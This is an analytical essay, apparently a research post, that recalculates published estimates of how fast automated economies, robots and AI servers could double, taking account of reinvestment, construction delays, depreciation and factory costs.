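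How much of the output is reinvested depends partly on who owns the machines and what they want. A few very rich owners might consume only a tiny fraction of what their machines produce. But the interview with Imas also covers a model by Seth Benzell, one of the hosts, in which automation leads people to run down their savings and leaves the economy with advanced technology and little capital. This can happen when young workers do most of the saving and older people spend what they own, because automation cuts the wages that would have paid for new machines.

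Inheritance may matter more once people can no longer build wealth from wages. Forethought's *Will Automation Cause Runaway Inequality*, an interview with Trammell, covers the growing importance of family dynasties and whether autocracies could outgrow democracies. Binder gives a reason why autocracies might. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but a state that owned automated factories would need them for neither. Its rulers could hold consumption down and reinvest nearly everything without worrying about losing tax revenue. They could also spend the money on themselves, as many rulers of oil-rich states have done.

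## Construction and delivery delays

A company that reinvests all its earnings still has to wait for its new machines. Suppose the company with 100 robots pays for each new one when it places the order and receives it a year later. Its fleet then doubles in 2.5 years instead of 1.7.

A one-year delivery delay slows the fleet's growth because last year's earnings, from a smaller fleet, paid for the robots arriving today. The delay makes little difference in an economy growing at 3% a year, where last year's earnings were 97% of today's, but it matters much more in an economy that doubles every year, where they were only half.

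### The growth equation with a fixed delay

Let τ be the time between paying for a machine and putting it to work. If the fleet grows steadily at rate g, its value τ years ago was K × e^(−gτ). The company spent a share s of its output then, so the machines arriving now are worth sAK × e^(−gτ) per year. Wear removes δK. Subtracting wear and dividing by K gives g = sA × e^(−gτ) − δ, or:

g + δ = sA × e^(−gτ)

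Here K counts only working machines, and machines don't start to wear until they start work. For the robot company, with A = 0.5, δ = 0.10, full reinvestment and a one-year delay, g is 0.28 per year. For example, a $10 million fleet earns $5 million a year, but new robots arrive at a rate of only $3.8 million a year because they were bought with the smaller earnings of a year ago. Subtracting $1 million a year of wear leaves growth of $2.8 million a year.

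A delay slows growth but can't stop it. When g is zero, e^(−gτ) equals 1 whatever the delay, so the break-even condition is still sA = δ. Delays also postpone the first doubling after automation, but this equation gives only the steady growth rate that follows.

A delay of τ years in finishing a factory has the same effect as multiplying its price by e^(gτ), because the money spent on it would have grown by that factor if it had gone into machines that were already earning. *The AI industrial explosion* points out that a two-year delay adds about 10% to the cost of capital goods at an interest rate of 5%. In an economy growing at 0.8 per year, the same delay multiplies the cost by almost five.

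Measured capital costs already include some of the effect of delay, because builders pay interest while they wait. A strict calculation would therefore use the growth rate g minus the interest rate in the exponent. With g at 0.8 and a delay of six months, this correction changes the effective cost by only 2.5%.

### Solving for the growth rate

With full reinvestment and no wear, the equation becomes g = A × e^(−gτ). Multiplying both sides by τ × e^(gτ) gives:

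gτ × e^(gτ) = Aτ

The Lambert W function solves equations of this form: W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x. The growth rate is therefore:

g = W(Aτ)/τ

Most mathematical software can calculate W. Repeated substitution also works when Aτ is below about 2.7. Above that, the guesses swing back and forth without settling, but averaging each new guess with the previous one usually fixes this.

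| A (per year) | Payback period | Delay τ | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Doubling time without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 6 months | 0.70 | 1 year | 8 months |
| 1 | 1 year | 2 years | 0.43 | 1.6 years | 8 months |
| 10 | 5 weeks | 6 months | 2.7 | 3 months | 25 days |
| 100 | 4 days | 6 months | 5.7 | 6 weeks | 2.5 days |

With A = 10, the fleet doubles in three months even though each machine takes six months to arrive. This is possible because the owner keeps placing larger orders while earlier ones are still on the way. At any moment, the owner has paid for $2.77 of undelivered machines for every $1 of machines in operation.

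### Why very short payback periods stop mattering

Without a delay, cutting the payback period to a tenth also cuts the doubling time to a tenth. With a six-month delay, cutting the payback period from five weeks to less than four days only halves the doubling time, from three months to six weeks. This is because new machines still take six months to arrive, even when existing machines earn enough to buy them almost at once.

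A small percentage cut in the delay shortens the doubling time more than an equal percentage cut in the payback period when the delay is more than e (about 2.7) times the payback period. With a six-month delay and A = 1, halving the payback period cuts the doubling time from 11.8 months to 7.3, while halving the delay cuts it to 10.2. With the same delay and A = 10, halving the payback period cuts the doubling time from 3.1 months to 2.4, while halving the delay cuts it to 2.2.

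Binder's design for a minimal solar power system shows the same effect at an extreme. It has no storage or long-distance transmission, and its panels would repay the energy used to make them in 1.7 days. If energy were the only constraint, the system could double in 1.2 days. But the materials take an average of 1.8 days to process, which raises the doubling time to 2.3 days. Making the materials with the least energy that thermodynamics allows would cut the payback period to about a quarter, but the doubling time only to about 40% of its previous length. (These are limits on energy production alone, before counting the factories that make the panels.)

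A doubling time of a few weeks therefore requires very short delays as well as cheap machines. If an estimate gives a payback period of six weeks but no figure for the delay, the missing figure may be the more important one.

### When investment adjusts gradually

Some purchases begin producing within days and others take years. Erdil and Besiroglu represent this with investment that adjusts gradually to the amount people save. Ignoring depreciation, their model has two equations:

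dK/dt = I

dI/dt = η(sAK − I)

I is the rate at which working capital is added, and sAK is the rate at which owners save. If the two differ, investment moves towards saving at rate η, closing half the gap in 0.693/η years. The average delay is 1/η years.

In steady growth, capital and investment both grow at rate g. The first equation then gives I = gK, and the second gives gI = η(sAK − I). Substituting gK for I and dividing by K leaves a quadratic equation:

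g² + ηg − ηsA = 0

Its positive solution is:

g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4sA/η) − 1)

As η becomes very large, g approaches sA, the growth rate without a delay. When η = sA, the square root is √5, so:

g = sA × (√5 − 1)/2 = 0.618sA

When η = sA, growth is about 62% of the no-delay rate, and the doubling time is 1.6 times as long. With full reinvestment, this condition means that the average delay equals the payback period. For example, a machine might take an average of two years to arrive and then pay for itself in two years.

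Rearranging the quadratic gives g = sA × η/(η + g). The factor η/(η + g) replaces e^(−gτ) from the fixed-delay model and reduces growth less for the same average delay. When the average delay equals the payback period, growth is 62% of the no-delay rate in the gradual model and 57% in the fixed-delay model. The gap widens as machines become more productive. With A = 100 and an average delay of six months, the doubling time is 19 days in the gradual model and six weeks in the fixed-delay model.

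The gradual model gives faster growth because some of the equipment starts producing almost immediately, and those early returns can pay for more machines. The model may suit an economy that buys many kinds of equipment, but it is too optimistic for a factory that cannot produce anything until the building is finished. The choice of model matters little when the delay is short compared with the doubling time.

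Erdil and Besiroglu think 1/η is probably a few years. They conclude that we can safely ignore the delay's effect because A and s are even more uncertain. I think this understates how much the delay matters for their own result. Their example economy, which reinvests 20% of its output, grows at 0.30 per year without a delay. If 1/η is three years, the growth rate falls to 0.19 per year, or 21% a year compounded, which is below their 30% threshold for explosive growth. To reach the threshold, the economy would have to reinvest about 31% of its output.

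They also appear to have inverted the value of A. Their appendix uses A = 2/3 per year to argue that delays have little effect unless 1/η is much longer than 18 months. But growth of 0.30 per year at s = 0.2 requires A = 1.5 per year. With that value, 1/η should be compared with eight months instead of 18, so a delay of a few years is long enough to matter.

### Choosing the delay

The delay in these equations is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders spread their spending over the project. If a factory takes six months to build, the first materials become useful six months after they are bought, and the last ones almost immediately. With even spending, the average delay is three months. *The AI industrial explosion* therefore uses about half the construction time as the effective delay.

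We can check this approximation by spreading the spending evenly over a building time of B years. If factories worth N dollars a year are opening now, factories due to open a years from now are worth N × e^(ga). Adding up today's spending on all unfinished factories gives N × (e^(gB) − 1)/(gB). With full reinvestment and no wear, this must equal output, AK, while N must equal gK. Substituting and solving for g gives:

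g = ln(1 + AB)/B

With A = 1 and a building time of one year, the economy doubles in exactly one year. Approximating the building time by a fixed delay of half its length gives 11.8 months, which is close. With A = 10 and the same building time, the exact doubling time is 3.5 months and the approximation gives 3.1. The approximation becomes less accurate when the economy doubles several times during one construction project.

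Different assets can have different delays. For example, half of a workplace's cost might be for buildings, with an effective delay of one year, and half for equipment, with a delay of five weeks. We can multiply each cost by its own e^(gτ) and add the results. With A = 1 and no wear, this gives a doubling time of 1.04 years. Using the average delay for everything gives 1.01 years, which is close enough for most purposes.

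A buyer might wait several years for a large power transformer that takes three months to make, because the manufacturer has other orders to fill first. The waiting order uses no steel or factory time, so most of the wait doesn't tie up capital. Binder therefore uses fabrication time instead of the quoted delivery time. This is reasonable for steady growth, in which transformer factories expand along with everything else. During the transition, however, a backlog means there are too few transformer factories, and building more takes time. If buyers have to pay large deposits, that also ties up money, but the manufacturer can use it to expand.

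Faster construction usually costs more, since it can require overtime, extra machinery and prefabricated parts. Under the growth equation, shortening the effective delay by Δ years justifies a price up to e^(gΔ) times as high. For example, if builders cut construction time by six months, the effective delay falls by three months. This is worth a price increase of up to 1.3% at an interest rate of 5%, but up to 22% at a growth rate of 0.8 per year.

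Construction takes as long as it does today partly because returns are low, so a fast-growing economy would have reason to build faster. But an estimate that combines the shortest construction time on record with the average cost of a factory leaves out the extra cost of building quickly.

### How long factories take to build

Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI industrial explosion*, which implies an effective delay of 6 to 12 months. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, so with even spending its effective delay would be less than three months. Equipment delivery times range from weeks for standard machinery to more than a year for specialised items. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could plausibly finish factories in three to six months.

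The Shanghai factory shows that a large plant can go up quickly with existing methods and human workers. It is weaker evidence about an average factory, and much weaker evidence about a semiconductor plant, which needs a long period of testing and adjustment after construction. Estimates of the delay should include that period.

Binder's main results assume effective delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. The delay for structures corresponds to about a year of construction, so these results don't depend on every factory matching the Shanghai record. The table shows his growth rates with and without these delays, assuming everything is reinvested and allowing for more expensive mining and energy.

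| Use of equipment | Growth rate before delays (per year) | With delays | Reduction | Doubling time before delays (years) | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.51 | 0.45 | 12% | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.64 | 0.55 | 14% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Around the clock, with downtime | 0.70 | 0.59 | 16% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 168 hours a week, no downtime | 1.20 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.58 | 0.73 |

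The same delays reduce the faster growth rates by a larger percentage, as the equation predicts. Treating capital as a single stock, half structures and half equipment, gives similar results. With depreciation of 8% a year and an average delay of three and a half months, the formula gives growth rates of 0.58 and 0.90 for the last two rows, compared with Binder's 0.59 and 0.95.

*The AI industrial explosion* also tests longer delays, starting from a growth rate of 0.79 per year before the allowance for mining and energy. With an effective delay of two years for structures and six months for equipment, the growth rate falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from 10.5 months to 18. An effective delay of two years corresponds to about four years of construction, so building as slowly as we do today would not by itself prevent rapid growth in the paper's model.

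### Delays set for each industry

In a later calculation, Binder gives each industry its own delays. He separates the time needed to make a product, deliver it, build the plant that uses it and get that plant running. Assembly takes 9 to 12 months for an aircraft body and about a year for a ship's hull. Processing an advanced computer chip takes about 90 days, and producing steel takes three days. He adds a start-up period for 19 industries, including mining, chemicals, cement and semiconductors.

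His fast scenario assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative time and shortens physical work to the fastest demonstrated times. Some steps keep a minimum length because concrete has to cure and crops have to grow. Without delays, the economy grows at 0.79 per year and doubles in 10.5 months. The delays in the fast scenario lower the growth rate to 0.68, so doubling takes 12 months. The simpler model, with delays of six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment, gives a growth rate of 0.63 and a doubling time of 13 months.

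The close agreement suggests that grouping capital into structures and equipment loses little accuracy. It supports the delays themselves less strongly, because the fast scenario assumes record construction times everywhere and no wait for permits. Factories and other commercial buildings account for most of the slowdown in the detailed model, so the result depends heavily on how quickly builders can finish them. If structures kept an effective delay of one year, the simpler model would give a growth rate of 0.60 even with equipment available immediately, and the economy would double in about 14 months.

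## Published estimates for robots, recalculated

Published estimates of how fast robots could multiply range from weeks to years, mainly because they include different amounts of capital. Their authors largely agree on what a robot could earn. Forethought calculated a doubling time twice, first from the capital in American factories and then from the price of a single robot. Three other estimates also start from a single robot.

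### Factories that build factories

Forethought's first method compares a year's output from US manufacturing with the buildings and machines behind it. In 2022, manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. Dividing the capital by the value added gives:

P = $5.4 trillion / $2.6 trillion per year = 2.08 years

This is a payback period, though Forethought reads it as a doubling time of about two years. With full reinvestment and no wear, the doubling time would be 0.693 × 2.08, or 1.4 years. The formulas in Forethought's summary table are also upside down. Taken literally, they would give 0.48 for the factories and 2.4 for the robots, so the robots would appear to multiply five times more slowly than the factories instead of five times faster.

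Value added includes wages, so spending all of it on new factories assumes that labour is free. Forethought acknowledges this and puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If people still did the work and spent their wages on consumption, only $1.3 trillion a year would be left for new factories, and the payback period would be 4.2 years.

In an automated economy, robots do that work, so their price must be included in the capital cost. In Forethought's second method, a $100,000 robot does $240,000 of work a year, so replacing $1.3 trillion of yearly labour takes $0.54 trillion of robots. This raises total capital to $5.94 trillion and the payback period to 2.29 years, an increase of only about 10%.

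The next table adds the corrections one at a time. It uses the same 8% depreciation and average delay of three and a half months as the earlier calculations for the whole economy.

| Correction | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the payback period taken as the doubling time | | 2.1 |
| Include ln 2 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| Subtract 8% depreciation | 0.40 | 1.7 |
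| Add robots to replace the workers | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| Add an average delay of 3.5 months | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The corrected figure is close to the published one because the errors largely cancel.

The calculation still omits the capital of the mines, power companies and builders that manufacturers depend on. Including them could move the result either way, since builders own little equipment for the value they add and power companies own a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that manufacturers contribute $60 of every $100 of new capital, builders $30, and mines and power companies $10. Suppose also that these three groups need $2.08, $0.50 and $6 of capital per dollar of yearly output. The payback period for the whole chain is then:

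0.6 × 2.08 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.0 years

That is almost the same as for manufacturing alone, but a different mix could change the answer considerably. The manufacturing total also includes food, clothing and medicines, which don't help to build factories. Using data for separate industries can address both problems.

### Longer hours and better management

Forethought starts from a doubling time of two years and makes three adjustments. It treats construction time as a small factor, because builders have finished very ambitious factories in less than a year. It expects the cost of labour to matter less than the gain from running factories day and night. It then divides the doubling time by two to four, because it expects highly capable AI to manage factories much better than people do, and arrives at "roughly 1 year or less".

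In *The AI industrial explosion*, running plants around the clock with realistic downtime raises the growth rate with free labour from 0.61 to 0.85 per year. After adding 8% depreciation back to both rates, this is about a third more output per dollar of capital. Applying the same gain to Forethought's factories shortens the corrected doubling time from 2.2 years to 1.6.

The gain from better management is larger but has weaker support. Forethought starts with a factor of two for more productive workers and three for better-run firms, which multiply to six. It reduces this to between two and four because new factories are hard to build quickly. The factor of three comes from studies comparing firms, which found that a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.

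If output per dollar of factories and robots doubled, the corrected doubling time would be 13 months, and if it quadrupled, seven months. But a firm can produce more per worker just because it owns more machinery, and that advantage wouldn't speed up growth. A better operator also adds little output on some equipment. A skilled worker may assemble twice as many motors at the same bench but can't make a furnace melt steel twice as fast. Forethought's "1 year or less" estimate therefore depends mostly on a large improvement in production methods, while the factory data alone give about two years.

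### What one robot earns

Forethought's second method supposes that humanoid robots suddenly become available, able to do every physical task and to copy themselves without human help. A manual labourer in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by three because a robot can work day and night, and by two because AI direction would make it as productive as the best workers. A robot would therefore earn $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000. Forethought uses a price of $100,000, which a robot would repay in five months.

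MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a similar calculation in a footnote. They start with a $50,000 salary and multiply it by five, to $250,000, because a robot needs no nights, weekends or holidays off. They then subtract $25,000 for electricity, computing, maintenance and other depreciation, which leaves $225,000. Their robot also costs $100,000, so these inputs give a return of 225% a year, although the footnote gives 200%. They conclude that the robot would pay for itself in less than six months.

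Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, gave a rougher estimate in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that a factory worker might earn $50,000 a year, that the best workers earn more, and that one who never stopped would produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value. A $50,000 robot that replaced such a worker would pay for itself in "some months". A year later, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he expected that an industrial robot costing $50,000 to $100,000 and replacing several workers would pay for itself in well under a year. The second estimate assumes much better robots and software than exist today.

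Binder's robot has the shortest payback period. At $30 an hour for 8,760 hours, it replaces $262,800 of labour a year, so it earns back its $30,000 price in 0.114 years, or six weeks.

The table uses $300,000 for Shulman's "few hundred thousand". The last column multiplies each payback period by 0.693.

| Estimate | Robot price | Yearly earnings after stated costs | Payback period | Doubling time for robots alone |
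|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | $100,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| Shulman | $50,000 | $300,000 | 2 months | 6 weeks |
| Binder | $30,000 | $262,800 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |

The earnings are similar, so most of the difference comes from the price. Binder assumes that mass production brings the price to $30,000. *The AI industrial explosion* puts the current cost of humanoid robots in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. At $200,000, the payback period would be nine months instead of six weeks.

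The earnings estimates agree partly by coincidence. Forethought's robot works about 6,000 hours a year, assuming a labourer works 2,000, and earns $240,000 only because it is also twice as productive as an average worker. Binder reaches similar earnings by assuming longer hours and higher wages, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. Forethought bases its productivity figure on one study, but two others it cites, which cover mostly manual jobs, put even the very best workers at 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. Without any productivity gain, Forethought's robot would earn $120,000 a year and take ten months to repay its price.

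All four estimates value the robot's work at today's wages, so the doubling times in the table are best cases.

### Paying for new factories

The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years of production. When robots multiply quickly, most factories are new, and their owners have to pay for them before those years of production.

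Shulman raised this problem in the Patel interview by distinguishing a robot's financial return, which compares its earnings with its price, from its physical return, which depends on how long a full set of robots, computers, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another set. He argued that if a factory normally pays for itself over ten years but the economy has to double in one, the factory's cost per robot rises about tenfold.

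Forethought uses the same rule. It multiplies the part of the robot's price that covers the factory by the ratio of the factory's write-off period to the doubling time. If the manufacturer writes off the factory over ten years and the doubling time is one year, the multiplier is ten.

The fixed-life equation from the section on depreciation provides a test. In an economy that isn't growing, replacing factories that last ten years takes a tenth of their value each year. In an economy growing at rate g, replacement and expansion together take g/(1 − e^(−10g)) of their value. Dividing the second amount by the first gives the correct multiplier:

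multiplier = 10g / (1 − e^(−10g))

| Doubling time | Forethought's multiplier | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 6.9 |
| 2 years | 5 | 3.6 |
| 5 years | 2 | 1.8 |
| 20 years | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Forethought's rule overstates the cost of fast growth, again because it leaves out ln 2. It does not work for slow growth, because at a doubling time of 20 years it gives a lower factory cost per robot than there would be with no growth.

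Forethought then checks whether robots could double every two years. It reasons that a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months, while factory costs are only five times as high. The correct multiple is 4.8 (24 months divided by 5), which is slightly less than the fivefold increase in costs. But the comparison is also too pessimistic, because it applies that increase to the robot's whole price, and factories account for only part of the price.

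The manufacturing data suggest how large that part is. Writing off $5.4 trillion of capital over ten years costs $0.54 trillion a year, about a fifth of value added. If the same holds for robots, $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for factories, and the number of robots doubles in nine months. At that speed the multiplier is 9.1, which raises the factory cost to $183,000 per robot and the total to $263,000. A robot earning $240,000 a year repays that in 13 months, and multiplying by 0.693 gives the same doubling time of nine months.

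Even nine months is too short, because the calculation assumes that new factories cost as much as they do now. Their builders need cranes, steel mills and cement works, and those have to double as well. The price of a factory therefore contains the same kind of understated charge as the price of a robot, and so does the price of a steel mill. To count every charge along the chain, we have to divide all the capital by all the output, which is what Forethought's first method does. Once complete, the second method is the same calculation as the first, so their agreement on about a year isn't independent confirmation. (Forethought gives the second method less weight.)

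Shulman expects other savings to offset the tenfold rise in factory costs. He suggests that larger production runs, better designs and the removal of human labour might cut the cost of a $50,000 robot to $5,000, and that paying for factories quickly would then bring it back up. He concludes that the number of robots could double in less than a year. This is fairly robust given his assumptions, because even without any savings, and with factory charges making up the entire $50,000, the correct multiplier gives a doubling time of about 11 months. But this calculation also uses today's prices for new factories.

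Shulman applies the same reasoning to energy in the 80,000 Hours interview. According to studies he cites, thin-film solar panels in very sunny places can generate as much energy as was used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. If energy were the only constraint, the number of panels could therefore double in five and a half months. Those studies spread the energy needed to build a panel factory over five or ten years of production, so doubling would take longer during rapid expansion. He expects roughly another tenfold improvement in solar technology, which he thinks could cut the doubling time for energy to about a month.

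### How much haste costs

Forethought also lengthens its five-month doubling time to account for the cost of building quickly. A new factory usually takes one to two years to build. Forethought argues that to double the number of robots in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, about 50 times as fast as now, and the cost would rise steeply.

That requirement is too strict. Owners can order factories well before they need them, and order more each month as their earnings grow. The formula from the previous section for evenly spread spending, g = ln(1 + AB)/B, shows how much construction time B matters. With A = 2.4, the ratio for Forethought's robot, the doubling time is:

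- 3.5 months if new capital is ready at once
- 5 months if construction takes five months
- 6.8 months if construction takes a year
- 9.5 months if construction takes two years

A five-month doubling time would therefore require builders to work about two to five times as fast as they do now. Whenever the construction time equals the payback period, the doubling time equals both. These figures include no capital cost other than the robot's price, so they isolate the effect of slow construction.

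Forethought raises its estimate from five months to between one and two years to allow for new factories and haste. It then halves the result to "about 1 year or less", because human cognitive labour might make up half the cost of building a robot and AI could do that work almost for free.

Halving the doubling time is justified only if the robot's price is nearly all of the capital. The corrected factory calculation gives a doubling time of 2.2 years, which already excludes wages and includes the cost of the robots that replace workers. Even if those robots were free, the doubling time would fall only to 2.0 years, because the factories would still cost the same.

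Forethought ends its discussion with reasons to expect doubling times at the shorter end of its range. People would help at first, existing factories could switch to making robots, and solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years. It still concludes that the first doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years". Its main text, however, gives about one year, and its next calculation starts from that figure. The growth of these products is weak evidence for either estimate, because a single industry can double by drawing steel, power and workers from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do.

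### Why a lower bound can also be a best case

MacAskill and Moorhouse call their robot calculation a "soft lower bound" on growth. It is a lower bound because it assumes that new robots are funded only by the earnings of existing ones. With returns of 200% a year, outside investors would rush to buy robots too. The number of robots could then grow faster than their earnings allow, limited only by how fast factories can make them, until the market is saturated. The bound is soft because owners might not reinvest everything they earn.

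This is a reasonable argument about the first robots. If a million of them, worth $100 billion, earn $225 billion a year and outside investors add another $225 billion, the stock of robots grows twice as fast as it could on its own earnings. When there are 100 times as many robots, the same outside investment adds only 1% to what they earn. By that point the robots also need new workplaces, and today's wage no longer measures what another robot would add. The calculation can therefore be both a lower bound on how fast the first robots multiply and an upper bound on how fast an automated economy can keep growing.

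The same footnote gives a second example, in which automated factories can double in two years and three quarters of them make more factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the total grows by 75% every two years, so it doubles about every two and a half years. With continuous reinvestment and before depreciation, the growth rate is three quarters of 0.347 per year and the doubling time is 2.7 years. They choose two years as an illustration, after noting that new power plants and high-tech factories take about one to three years to build. But the doubling time depends on how much a finished factory produces as well as how long it takes to build.

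Their conclusion that output could double "every few years or even months" includes both timescales because the calculation that gives months counts only robots, while the one that gives years counts factories.

### From six weeks to a year

Binder's two results differ for the same reason, and we can work out from his figures how much capital the shorter one omits. The $262,800 a robot earns in a year is its marginal product in an existing workplace, but the whole economy's growth depends on the average output per dollar of all its capital.

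With plants running around the clock, Binder's economy grows at 0.79 per year after paying for robots and computing. Adding back 8% depreciation gives an A of 0.87. If labour accounts for half of output, as in Forethought's rough estimate, we can calculate output and capital per robot.

| | One robot in an existing workplace | One robot with its share of all capital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $30,000 | $604,000 |
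| Yearly output | $263,000 | $526,000 |
| Payback period | 6 weeks | 60 weeks |

The capital is 20 times the price of the robot, but the output is only twice what the robot earns, so the payback period is ten times as long. (A different labour share would change the dollar amounts in the second column, but not the 60 weeks.)

Multiplying 60 weeks by 0.693 gives a doubling time of 42 weeks. Depreciation raises it to 46 weeks, and construction delays raise it further to about a year, the figure in Binder's headline. Robots alone double in about four weeks, so the economy takes 11 to 13 times as long.

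In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder uses the six-week payback period to support the claim that robots would make labour almost free, not as a forecast for the economy.

### The estimates on a common basis

We can recalculate all the robot estimates with Forethought's factory data. Each dollar of yearly output needs $2.08 of factory capital and half a dollar of labour. For a robot with price c and net output v, the payback period of the whole system is:

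P = 2.08 + 0.5 × c/v

Binder's robot gives 2.13 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's gives 2.30. The robots' own payback periods differ by a factor of almost four, but the robots are such a small part of the capital that this difference barely changes the result.

The second-to-last column of the table uses this payback period, 8% depreciation, an average delay of three and a half months and full reinvestment. Running factories around the clock would shorten all the recalculated times to about 1.5 or 1.6 years. Reinvesting only half of output (before subtracting depreciation) at today's running hours would lengthen them to about five years. The recalculated times assume that each robot needs as much equipment as a worker does today, so they would be shorter if robots needed less. The last row gives Binder's economy-wide figure for comparison, which comes from different data and already allows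 for round-the-clock running, delays and more expensive mining.

| Estimate | Published result | Doubling time from the same inputs, with ln 2 | Doubling time with factories, wear and delays | What the published calculation leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, factories | About 2 years, adjusted to 1 year or less | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | Wear, the cost of robots, capital outside manufacturing |
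| Forethought, one robot | 5 months, adjusted to 1 year or less | 3.5 months | 2.2 years | Running costs, wear, the full cost of new factories |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, one robot | Less than 6 months | 3.7 months | 2.2 years | Factories and workplaces |
| Shulman, one robot | Payback in some months, doubling in less than a year | 6 weeks | 2.0 years | Running costs, wear, the rising cost of new factories |
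| Binder, one robot | 6-week payback | 4 weeks | 2.0 years | Factories, workplaces, wear, delays |
| Binder, whole economy | About 1 year | Already included | 1.2 years (his own figure) | Consumption, better production methods |

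## Workers that run on computer chips

An AI system that does office work needs no robot body, so its capital cost is a share of a data centre. With the inputs in *The AI industrial explosion*, the same server either pays for itself in 17 days or wears out before it has earned the price of a replacement, depending on how we value its work.

### One server, two valuations

Binder's server contains eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI systems). It costs $275,000, and its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking brings the total to about $425,000.

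Suppose the owner rents it out at $2.50 per GPU-hour and customers use the chips 80% of the time. A year's rent is then:

8 × $2.50 × 8,760 × 0.8 = $140,000

Electricity, property, advertising and other purchases take about 45% of this, or $63,000, which leaves $77,000.

Binder assumes that the server can replace 130 employees who each earn $70,000 a year, so its work is worth $9.1 million a year.

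| Valuation | Yearly revenue | After running costs | A (per year) | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental price | $140,000 | $77,000 | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| Wages of 130 workers | $9.1 million | $9.0 million | 21 | 17 days |

If owners could keep earning those wages and new servers started work at once, the number of servers would double every 12 days. With an average delay of six months, it would double every ten weeks.

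Binder's main text gives the payback period as "about a week", which doesn't match the inputs in his appendix. A one-week payback would require each replaced worker to earn $170,000, or $110,000 even if we counted only the $275,000 server and not the rest of the data centre. Binder revised his computing costs in May 2026, so the figure may be left over from an earlier version.

At the rental price of $2.50, a server with a five-year life earns only 91% of its cost, so a fleet of them would shrink. A rent of $2.64 or a life of five and a half years would be enough to break even. Buildings and power equipment also last longer than chips. If the $150,000 of capital outside the server lasted 15 years, the data centre could replace itself and double in about 13 years.

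The 45% figure for running costs matters even more. It comes from US statistics on data processing and hosting companies in general, with the electricity share raised to 3.8% of revenue to suit AI. If electricity were the only running cost, the payback period would fall to 3.2 years and the fleet would double in 3.4 years, even if everything wore out after five years.

The rent is about $1,080 a year for each worker the server supposedly replaces, or 54 cents per hour of work, compared with a wage of $35. Employers who could replace a $70,000 employee this cheaply would bid up the rent. Today's rent is so low because AI systems can't yet do the whole job. When systems that could do it first arrived, a server would earn more than today's rent, but after servers had multiplied, they would earn less than the wage for the same work.

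Binder's growth rates for the whole economy don't use the 17-day payback. His model uses the rent to calculate how much capital a data centre needs per dollar of computing it sells, and the wage only to calculate how much computing replaces a worker. Firms in the model buy about 1.5 cents of computing for each dollar of labour they replace, so they keep nearly all the savings.

### How much computing a worker needs

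The figure of 130 workers depends on how much computing it takes to do a person's job. Engineers measure computing power in floating-point operations (simple arithmetic steps) per second, or FLOP/s, and one PFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s. Binder's server runs at about 30 PFLOP/s, and he assumes that one PFLOP/s can match a human brain. Since an employee works only 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, one worker-equivalent needs 0.23 PFLOP/s on average, so the server can do the work of 30 / 0.23 = 130 people.

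The one PFLOP/s figure comes from Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, which considers several ways to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. Carlsmith puts the most weight on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thinks neurons probably fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, which would mean 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s.

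Carlsmith puts the odds at better than even that a computer running at one PFLOP/s could match people's performance on mental tasks. This assumes that somebody has written suitable software, which could prove extremely difficult. He is estimating an amount that would suffice, not the minimum. He is more convinced by the arguments that less would suffice than by the arguments that more is needed. But another of his methods, which scales up from artificial neural networks that imitate the retina, gives 10 to 100,000 PFLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

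The next table applies his main range to Binder's server, with running costs fixed at $63,000 a year.

| Computing to match a brain (PFLOP/s) | Workers replaced per server | Wages replaced per year | Payback period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13,000 | $910 million | 4 hours |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | $91 million | 1.7 days |
| 1 | 130 | $9.1 million | 17 days |
| 10 | 13 | $910,000 | 6 months |
| 100 | 1.3 | $91,000 | 15 years |

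If doing one worker's job takes 100 PFLOP/s, the server replaces less in wages than it earns in rent today, and it would wear out long before it paid for itself. It could replace itself within five years only if the job took no more than about 62 PFLOP/s.

High computing needs would also slow growth across the whole economy. When Binder raises both computing needs and robot costs tenfold, the growth rate with plants running around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. With a hundredfold increase in computing needs, which Binder doesn't test, each dollar of yearly output would need about $2.30 of data-centre capital if labour accounts for half of output. That is twice as much as all other capital combined, and the economy would take more than a decade to double.

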